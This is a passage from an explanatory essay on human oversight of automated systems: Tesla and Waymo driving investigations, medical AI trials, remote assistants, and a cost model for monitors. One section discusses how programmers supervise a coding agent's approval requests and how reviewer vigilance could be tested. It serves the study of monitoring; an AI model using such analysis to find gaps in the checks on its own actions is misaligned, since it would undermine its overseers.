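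In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, and *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the agency's doubts. Updated cars had already been in 20 crashes of the three kinds in the table. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also added a setting that switched off cruise control when the driver overrode the steering, which would have made an accidental override more obvious, but owners of recalled cars had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on.

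Twenty crashes after the update aren't enough to tell whether it helped, because a partly effective remedy would still leave some crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and for the number of warnings and suspensions. With those figures, the agency could compare crash rates and see whether drivers had become more attentive or were just receiving more reminders.

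### Full Self-Driving and drivers with no time to react

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA had asked why drivers using Autopilot failed to act when they had time, and in its FSD investigations it has also asked whether drivers had time to act.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that some cars stopped at the red light and then set off again. A driver takes 2.72 seconds on average to take over, and in that time a car accelerating at 2 m/s² travels over 7 meters, which is far enough to put it in the crossing traffic. Watching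 the road doesn't help much if the car gives no sign of a mistake before making it. By December at least 80 violations had been reported, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that reduce what the cameras can detect. FSD is supposed to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the loss of visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to the stage that usually precedes a recall decision, and in July it was still requesting data from Tesla (NHTSA,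 *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

There may have been more such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying them consistently. The company took seven months to report the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023. Electrek reported that NHTSA was separately examining how Tesla reports crashes. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics. Federal filings have since listed three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly in use, but Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

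Distracted supervision is less dangerous when the car moves slowly. NHTSA also examined a feature that lets owners move a Tesla remotely, and found that owners sometimes had a limited view of the surroundings. It closed that case because the incidents were rare and minor, with no airbag deployments or towed cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

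### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Insurers can compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't, instead of starting from a set of crashes. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published such comparisons for Nissan and BMW cars. Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced crashes, but there was no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced them further.

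This doesn't show that partial automation is useless or dangerous, because insurance records show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%. Differences in headlights or in how cautious the buyers are could easily hide or imitate a change that small. A system that made those miles 50% more dangerous would be just as hard to detect. But the studies do count against strong claims of benefit, and they are consistent with drivers relaxing enough to roughly cancel the benefit of the automation. Emergency braking may do better because the driver keeps driving and the system acts only when the driver has failed.

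### How people supervise software agents

Some of the most detailed usage data now comes from programmers who supervise software agents. Claude Code can require the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. New users let the agent work without these requests in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

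Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The difference could also arise because experienced users give the agent longer and harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent initiated much of the supervision.

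Neither the 93% nor the interruptions measure *c*. If one request in 1,000 would do serious damage, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and one who clicks "yes" without reading would approve 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, for example by planting a few fake requests that look harmful but do no damage. Still, the shift from checking each action to intervening occasionally is what one would expect from the experiments on complacency if the system is usually right. Unlike a driver, a programmer can also undo many mistakes afterward.

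### Failures that people stopped

Accident files contain many cases of failed human monitoring because successful monitoring rarely ends in an accident. In 2008, faulty sensor data made the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The pilots regained control and landed. Many people were injured, but all 315 on board survived. The case is well known partly because of the injuries, and it might have received little attention if everyone had been wearing a seat belt.

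Uber's operators also had successes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, one operator steered a test car away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane. The test car hit a parked vehicle, so the event appears in NTSB records as one of 37 crashes and incidents. If the operator had steered into an empty space, the event probably would not have been listed.

The FSD investigation contains a partial record of crashes that drivers prevented. Of its 58 incidents, 44 did not end in a crash, and most of the reports were owner complaints. Some drivers in those 44 incidents presumably braked or steered in time, while others may have been lucky that the intersection was empty. Drivers who intervened and thought no more about it would not have filed a complaint.

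Even a complete log of interventions would overstate how well monitoring works, because some takeovers don't prevent any harm. Uber tried to separate these cases by asking operators to classify each takeover on a tablet, which had one button for a potentially hazardous situation and another for odd but harmless behavior. Engineers can also simulate what would have happened without the takeover, as they do in road tests, but usually only the manufacturer has the data to do this for privately owned cars.

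## Medical trials of AI working alone and with clinicians

Medical researchers can measure how much a human check improves or worsens a machine's results. Software, a doctor, and a doctor using the software can all judge the same X-ray, and researchers can compare their answers with a biopsy, a later scan or the verdict of a specialist panel. By contrast, when a driver brakes before an automated car does, nobody learns for certain whether the car would have stopped.

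Most of these trials report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. IDx-DR is software that checks for this damage in photographs taken at a family doctor's office. In 2018 it became the first software in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a result without a clinician reading the images.

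Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind that decision. Some of them worked for the software's maker. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist center in Wisconsin graded those. Both results were available for 819 people:

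| | Disease, according to the center | No disease or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 (4%) needed a specialist. Few of those 25 had the most dangerous forms of the disease. Based on the photographs, 38 people in the trial had sight-threatening disease, and the software detected it in 37.

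The software also checks whether each photograph is good enough to use. If it isn't, the operator tries again, and may have to widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. Even so, 33 people never got a result, and ten of them had the disease. A clinic that sent all 33 home would have found 173 of 208 cases (83%), while one that referred them all to a specialist would have found 183 (88%). Safety therefore depends partly on what the clinic does when the software gives no result, just as it depends partly on what happens when a car leaves its operational design domain.

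Another 40 people had no complete grade from the center. If the software was wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%.

The alternative to the software is often no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as doctors recommend. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors' sensitivity ranged from 33% to 73%. If half the people with the disease saw doctors who detect 73% of the cases they examine, those doctors would find 37% of all cases. The software could find as many by testing 42% of the people with the disease. Asking the family doctor to confirm each result would probably add little, because few family doctors are trained to read retinal photographs.

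According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system, and the maker accepts liability for the results by contract.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Software for chest X-rays usually has a narrower role, reporting only the images it rates as clearly normal and leaving the rest to radiologists. Developers can make the threshold for "clearly normal" as strict as they like, but a stricter threshold leaves more images for radiologists to read.

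Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, measured this trade-off on X-rays from four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results for three settings:

| Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, so they missed far more abnormal X-rays than the software did at any of these settings. But the software's mistakes tended to be worse. At the same sensitivity as the reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. Plesner attributes this to the software lacking information that radiologists have about why the patient came in. Software that works alone therefore has to be more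 sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quotes Plesner as estimating that the software could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays at these hospitals with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports.

Results vary widely elsewhere. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies. Four of them show how much the choice of measure matters:

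| Setting | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 55% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 1 in 1,090 |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71% | 749 of 19,632 (4%) | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hospital in Singapore | 20,944 | 29% | 299 of 12,711 (2%) | 1 in 20 |

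In the Indian study, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. So few people had anything wrong that a program clearing every X-ray would have been wrong only three times in 1,000. In Singapore the software missed only 2% of abnormal X-rays, but a "normal" report was much less reliable than in India because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays.

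The Moscow figures look too good. They include no false alarms, and their share of abnormal X-rays is 45%, above the usual range of 1% to 20% given by Vasilev and colleagues. Every X-ray that the software did not clear may have been counted as abnormal. If only 10% of all the X-rays were abnormal, the 290 misses would be 0.5% of the abnormal ones, not 0.1%. Vasilev also led the Moscow study. The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, although only two of the 11 studies tested them on X-rays as they came in.

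European regulators have already approved some unsupervised reporting. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe the first approval, for a product from the company Oxipit, and explain that UK law still requires a person to sign off each report. In *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Blake (2026) says that the company Vara received European certification in September for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist.

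### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a large randomized trial in Sweden, compared this with using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each one. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it helped the radiologists interpret the images.

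In the first analysis, of 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference just missed statistical significance. In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

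Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The latest results therefore include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. The AI group had 12% fewer, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

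MASAI is strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human reader if AI chooses which ones do. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't test whether AI can read them alone. It therefore can't show how many cancers the remaining radiologist caught that the software would have missed, or how many correct warnings the radiologist dismissed.

### When people and AI do worse together

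Experiments that do include AI alone give a less reassuring picture of human checks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments, some with doctors and others with students or online workers. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues express the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

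| Performance of people with AI, compared with... | *g* |
|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| the better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| the better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |
| the better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| the better of the two, in tasks that create text, images or other content | +0.19 |

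The gain in creative tasks was small enough to be chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices was not.

The first two rows show that people usually did better with an AI assistant than without one, but that adding a human supervisor to AI often made the results worse. A hospital that cites the first finding as evidence for human oversight is using the wrong comparison, because that finding doesn't show what the person adds to the AI.

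In one experiment in the analysis, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and AI with 73%, but people using AI reached only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and AI 73%, and people using AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Across the studies, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

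Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, without practice. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.30). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

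Radiologists may not get much useful feedback either. A missed cancer can take two years to appear, and the patient may go to another hospital.

### Doctors who accept bad advice or reject good advice

Some researchers deliberately put mistakes in the AI's advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73%, and those who received only correct advice scored 85%.

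In an earlier experiment, reported by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category. When the suggestion was deliberately wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. This resembles the automation complacency described above, although the radiologists had the image in front of them and no other task to do.

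Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Doctors rejecting correct answers explains only part of the gap between 76% and 92%. The researchers wrote careful prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas a doctor who asked it a narrow question might never have received its full diagnosis.

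### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

The gap between doctors and AI has since widened on some hard cases. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
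|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduced the test. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for any other findings, which a second language model, acting as gatekeeper, reveals only on request. This is closer to real diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam, in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts.

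The doctors were generalists, and hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, as the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) also notes. The 36% is therefore a fair figure for a generalist working alone, but not for a hospital.

Simulated patients also don't forget symptoms, refuse tests or get worse while waiting. The hard cases all have a definite diagnosis, usually an uncommon one, so they can't show how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently.

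### When a human check helps

Suppose a doctor reviews MAI-DxO's answers to 100 of the hard cases, of which 83 are right and 17 are wrong. If the doctor corrects 36% of the wrong answers, about six are fixed. The review does more good than harm only if the doctor overrules fewer than about six (7%) of the 83 right answers. This is the condition given earlier for monitoring, that *ec* must be larger than *h*.

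If the machine were right 99% of the time and the doctor still corrected 36% of its errors, the doctor could wrongly overrule only about one in 275 of its correct answers before the two together became less accurate than the machine alone. As the machine improves, a reviewer has to be much better at spotting its errors or much more reluctant to overrule it.

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors matter more to patients than others. A radiologist who overrules the software too often but catches the collapsed lungs it misses may lower the average accuracy and still save lives. The Danish results make this plausible, since the software's misses were more serious than the radiologists'.

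A check also does less harm when its alarms lead only to another look. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' finished reports and flagged 5,289 possible disagreements. An outside radiologist narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 missed findings, including 25 lung nodules. The software raised about 150 false alarms for every miss it found. These took up the outside radiologist's time but didn't change any patient's treatment.

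Radiologists can avoid being influenced by an AI if they read each scan before seeing its result. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Any of the three could send the case to a group discussion. Using all three readers worked better than using two radiologists alone, though it saves no reading time.

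For some tasks, a person can't usefully intervene. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for specialists in medical regulation, gives the example of robotic eye surgery, where immediate human control may be less safe than letting the machine finish. The chapter recommends supervising such a device by reviewing its results afterward.

These findings are evidence against the premise that a human check always makes a machine safer, but they don't apply directly to driving. The fake-review AI was wrong 27% of the time, so its users saw many errors, while a driver may go years without seeing one and then have three seconds to respond.

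### Rare diseases, new scanners and repeated errors

A medical trial may include few patients with a particular condition, just as a road test may include few miles in fog. The IDx-DR trial included 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and the software detected all of them. It could still miss up to 17% of such cases, by the reasoning used earlier for failure-free tests. It can also miss diseases it wasn't designed to detect. Eleven people had a sign of possible glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. An eye specialist looking for diabetic damage might have noticed the sign.

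Performance can change with the equipment and the patients. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, ten points higher than in the clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker ran a new study at eight primary care sites when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. That camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina.

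Some hospitals will use a product without first running their own study. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested an Oxipit product other than the autonomous one on 1,470 mostly ambulatory patients. The product found 36 of 65 lung nodules and reported no findings on 93 of the 263 X-rays that had findings. Nash and colleagues warn that accuracy can also drift after installation, as scanners and patients change. If no radiologist reads the X-rays the AI clears, the usual audits, which compare one reader with another, will no longer detect this drift.

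Software can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. If a radiologist tends to miss a certain kind of tumor, this affects that radiologist's patients, and a second opinion at another hospital may catch the tumor. But the second reading may miss it too if both hospitals use the same software.

Hospitals that use the same software can also find a fault in it more easily, provided they check its work and pool the results. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has cleared. Suppose AI clears 100,000 X-rays a year at one hospital, one in 1,000 of those is abnormal, and radiologists recheck 5%. They would expect to find five misses a year. If a faulty update doubled the miss rate, they would expect to find ten, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A hundred such hospitals pooling their results would expect to find about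 42 misses a month before the update and 83 after it, and would almost certainly notice the change.

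## What continuous monitoring costs and what can replace it

Hospitals pay radiologists to check software, and Waymo pays specialists to sit in its freeway test cars. Whether such a monitor is worth the money depends on how often the automation fails, how much harm each failure causes and how often the monitor prevents that harm.

### When a monitor is worth the cost

Monitoring pays for itself when

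λ × *d* × *H* > *w* + *m*,

where

- λ is the rate of dangerous failures per hour,
- *d* is the chance that the monitor averts the harm,
- *H* is the cost of the harm,
- *w* is the hourly cost of monitoring, and
- *m* is the hourly cost of harm from the monitor's mistaken interventions.

Here are two imaginary systems:

| | Early system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (λ) | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
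| Chance that the monitor averts the harm (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cost of the harm (*H*) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Value of monitoring | $50 an hour | $0.30 an hour |

A monitor who costs $30 an hour is worth paying for in the early system, as long as mistaken interventions cost less than $20 an hour. In the mature system, nearly all of that $30 would be wasted. A driver who has to sit in the car anyway needs no wages, but would probably pay more than 30 cents an hour to be able to read instead of monitoring.

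Failures are 100 times rarer in the mature system, but monitoring is worth 167 times less because *d* is also lower. There are good reasons to expect *d* to fall as automation improves. Someone who monitors for 2,000 hours a year would encounter a failure about once every five years with the early system and once every 500 years with the mature one. Someone monitoring the mature system therefore gets no practice and, as in the experiments on complacency, has little reason to expect a failure. Developers also tend to fix the obvious failures first, so the remaining ones may give less warning.

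Mistaken interventions don't necessarily become rarer, so if λ keeps falling, *m* alone may eventually exceed the benefit of monitoring. Even a free monitor would then do more harm than good, like a doctor who reviews very accurate software.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a thousand deaths in one day the same as a thousand deaths spread over many years. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that cars that share software can fail together, for example because of a defective update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network. Human monitors in separate cars are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, so they may be more useful against such failures than the formula implies.

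Monitors also help engineers improve the system. When an employee stops a car from entering a closed lane, engineers can study the case, and their fix can lower λ for the whole fleet. This benefit is largest early on, when there is most to fix.

Monitoring often protects people other than those who pay for it. A taxi company pays *w*, but much of *H* falls on pedestrians and other drivers. If the company had to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it would value a monitor of the early system at $10 an hour instead of $50, and would stop monitoring too soon. A company that sells Level 2 cars has the opposite incentive, because its customers monitor for free and it saves no wages by making monitoring unnecessary.

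The largest practical problem is that nobody knows λ for a new system. Suppose engineers think a new system is equally likely to be as good as the early one or the mature one. A monitor is then worth about $25 an hour on average, almost entirely because the system might be no better than the early one. Without knowing λ, nobody can show either that the monitor is worth the money or that removing it is safe.

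Using human monitors to show that dangerous failures are rare is expensive. By the 3/*T* rule, engineers need 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours. At $30 an hour, the monitors would cost $900,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million hours would take 3 million hours and $90 million. Koopman says in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update, new equipment or new service area can weaken the earlier evidence, so a company may have to pay to collect some of it again.

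### Wages, fatigue and skill

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, February 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving. Paying someone $30 an hour to sit in each moving car would cost $4.8 million a week, which is $1.20 a mile or $12 a ride.

Waymo's crash record allows a rough estimate of what monitoring would cost per crash prevented. Its 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets would have taken about 10.9 million hours at the same speed, and monitors would have cost about $326 million. The cars were in 183 injury crashes. If monitors had prevented 30% of them, each prevented crash would have cost about $6 million. That percentage is probably generous, since the total includes crashes that other drivers caused. Only about three of the 183 crashes caused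 serious injury or death. The cost per prevented crash could be very different on freeways, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered construction zones.

If fatigue means that monitors need half an hour of rest after every half hour of watching, each car needs two of them, at $60 an hour. Employers also have to pay for practice, because people who only watch lose the skill they need to take over. One eight-hour training day a month would add about 5% to a full-time monitor's wages.

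### The cost of waiting for a safer system

The largest cost may come from delay, if a demand for proof keeps automation off the road when it is already safer than people. Nidhi Kalra, who had worked with Paddock on the mileage calculations described earlier, estimated this cost for the United States with David Groves in 2017. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

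| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect, or about 90% safer |
| Time until automated cars do 80% of all driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference of 520,000 lives is about 14 years of US road deaths at the 2016 rate. In the early scenario, the cars improve as they drive more and are nearly perfect by 2035. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people buy them and how much people drive. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of them.

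That result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on a large scale. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible. Waymo's record is some evidence against this view, since it had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark with only about 3,000 cars. But it did so by running driverless cars on public roads in a few cities, so its experience supports a gradual release more than a long wait.

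The scenarios also don't compare monitored cars with unmonitored ones. A rule that requires monitoring still allows supervised cars on the road, where they can save lives and collect data. The rule therefore leads to fewer avoidable deaths than the late scenario suggests, unless paying for monitors keeps the fleet very small.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer, so a policy of releasing cars at that point could easily release some that are 10% more dangerous. Kalra herself calculated with Paddock that showing a 20% lower death rate would take 11 billion miles, and she acknowledged that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (quoted in Said 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) starts from the same problem,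 that a developer can aim for a car safer than human drivers but still has to decide before release whether it will be.

Koopman and Widen also object that an early release may expose today's road users to extra risk to make future ones safer. They cite Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, which happened far sooner than expected from the death rate for human driving. The future benefit is also uncertain. Hackers could turn the cars into weapons, which the RAND model leaves out. Koopman notes that cheaper travel could increase total driving. If cars are 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in miles cancels the gain. Kalra and Groves did allow for changes in how much people drive.

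Kalra thinks the right point to release driverless cars is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She doesn't recommend the earliest point because a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. Her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

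### Remote staff who answer when the car asks

Driverless taxi companies have replaced the person in the car with remote assistants. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software can't confidently choose what to do, it sends them a question, and it can accept or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If moving cars average 25 miles per hour, the fleet's 4 million miles a week mean that about 950 cars are in motion on average, or 14 per assistant. At $30 an hour, the assistants would cost about 9 cents a mile, compared with $1.20 a mile for a monitor in every moving car.

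We can't tell from the staffing ratio how much help the cars need. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer almost nine questions an hour from every moving car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

The companies did report average one-way network delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but found no research or federal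 standard on how much delay would make remote *advice* dangerous.

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 meters during a 250-millisecond network delay. A remote assistant then needs seconds to understand the scene, so they couldn't prevent a sudden collision even over a perfect network. The delay matters much less if the car has already stopped and requested help, but it matters more at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

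A remote assistant can give a stopped car a wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The automation had stopped correctly, and a human intervention then made it break the law, a kind of mistake included in *m*.

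Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or an assistant without a US driver's license might have contributed to the incident. This assistant was in Michigan, so it seems unlikely that either problem resulted from using overseas staff. The incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene may have no good basis for rejecting the answer.

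Remote staff can also reduce harm after a crash. When a Waymo traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but struck a student, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. But remote assistants can't help with mistakes the car doesn't detect, such as treating a closed lane as open, because the car won't request help.

California now regulates this work. A draft of its rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time. The final rules, announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), set licensing and training requirements for both. Companies must also answer calls from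 police, firefighters and paramedics within 30 seconds.

The same rules set out how a company can stop using monitors. Before it can apply to offer a commercial service, it must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Even if the cars had no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, their true rate could be 60 per million miles, 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

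### Random audits and fleet-wide monitoring

Some mistakes that a car doesn't recognize are obvious to a person who watches the recording. A company with Waymo's mileage could have reviewers watch a random 1% of its driving, which is 1,600 hours a week. At $30 an hour, this would cost about 1.2 cents per mile driven. The reviewers would see a certain dangerous mistake once or twice a week if the cars made it once in 1,000 hours, but only about once in 14 months if the cars made it once in 100,000 hours.

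Random audits are therefore good at finding common mistakes that happen to do no harm, but they often miss rare ones. Reviewers can find more of the rare ones by also watching every case of hard braking, but they need the random sample to estimate how often the cars make mistakes without braking. An audit can't prevent an incident that has already been recorded, but it can lower λ afterward if engineers fix what the reviewers find.

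Fleet-wide monitoring combines reports from all the cars. Suppose a faulty update raises the rate of a dangerous event from 1 in 10,000 hours to 1 in 1,000. A single driver would go 1,000 hours, on average, before seeing one. In a fleet that drives 160,000 hours a week, the daily count would rise from about 2 to 23, and the company could halt the cars or restore the old software within a day. If it first sent the update to 5% of the fleet, it would see about one event a day in those cars instead of one every nine days. The company would need longer to confirm the fault but would expose far fewer people to it.

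This works only if the cars record the event or somebody reports it. California's new rules require companies to report system failures, stuck cars, hard braking and miles driven, and the UN regulation requires manufacturers to report serious events in service. These reports may not reveal a car that drives smoothly through roadworks.

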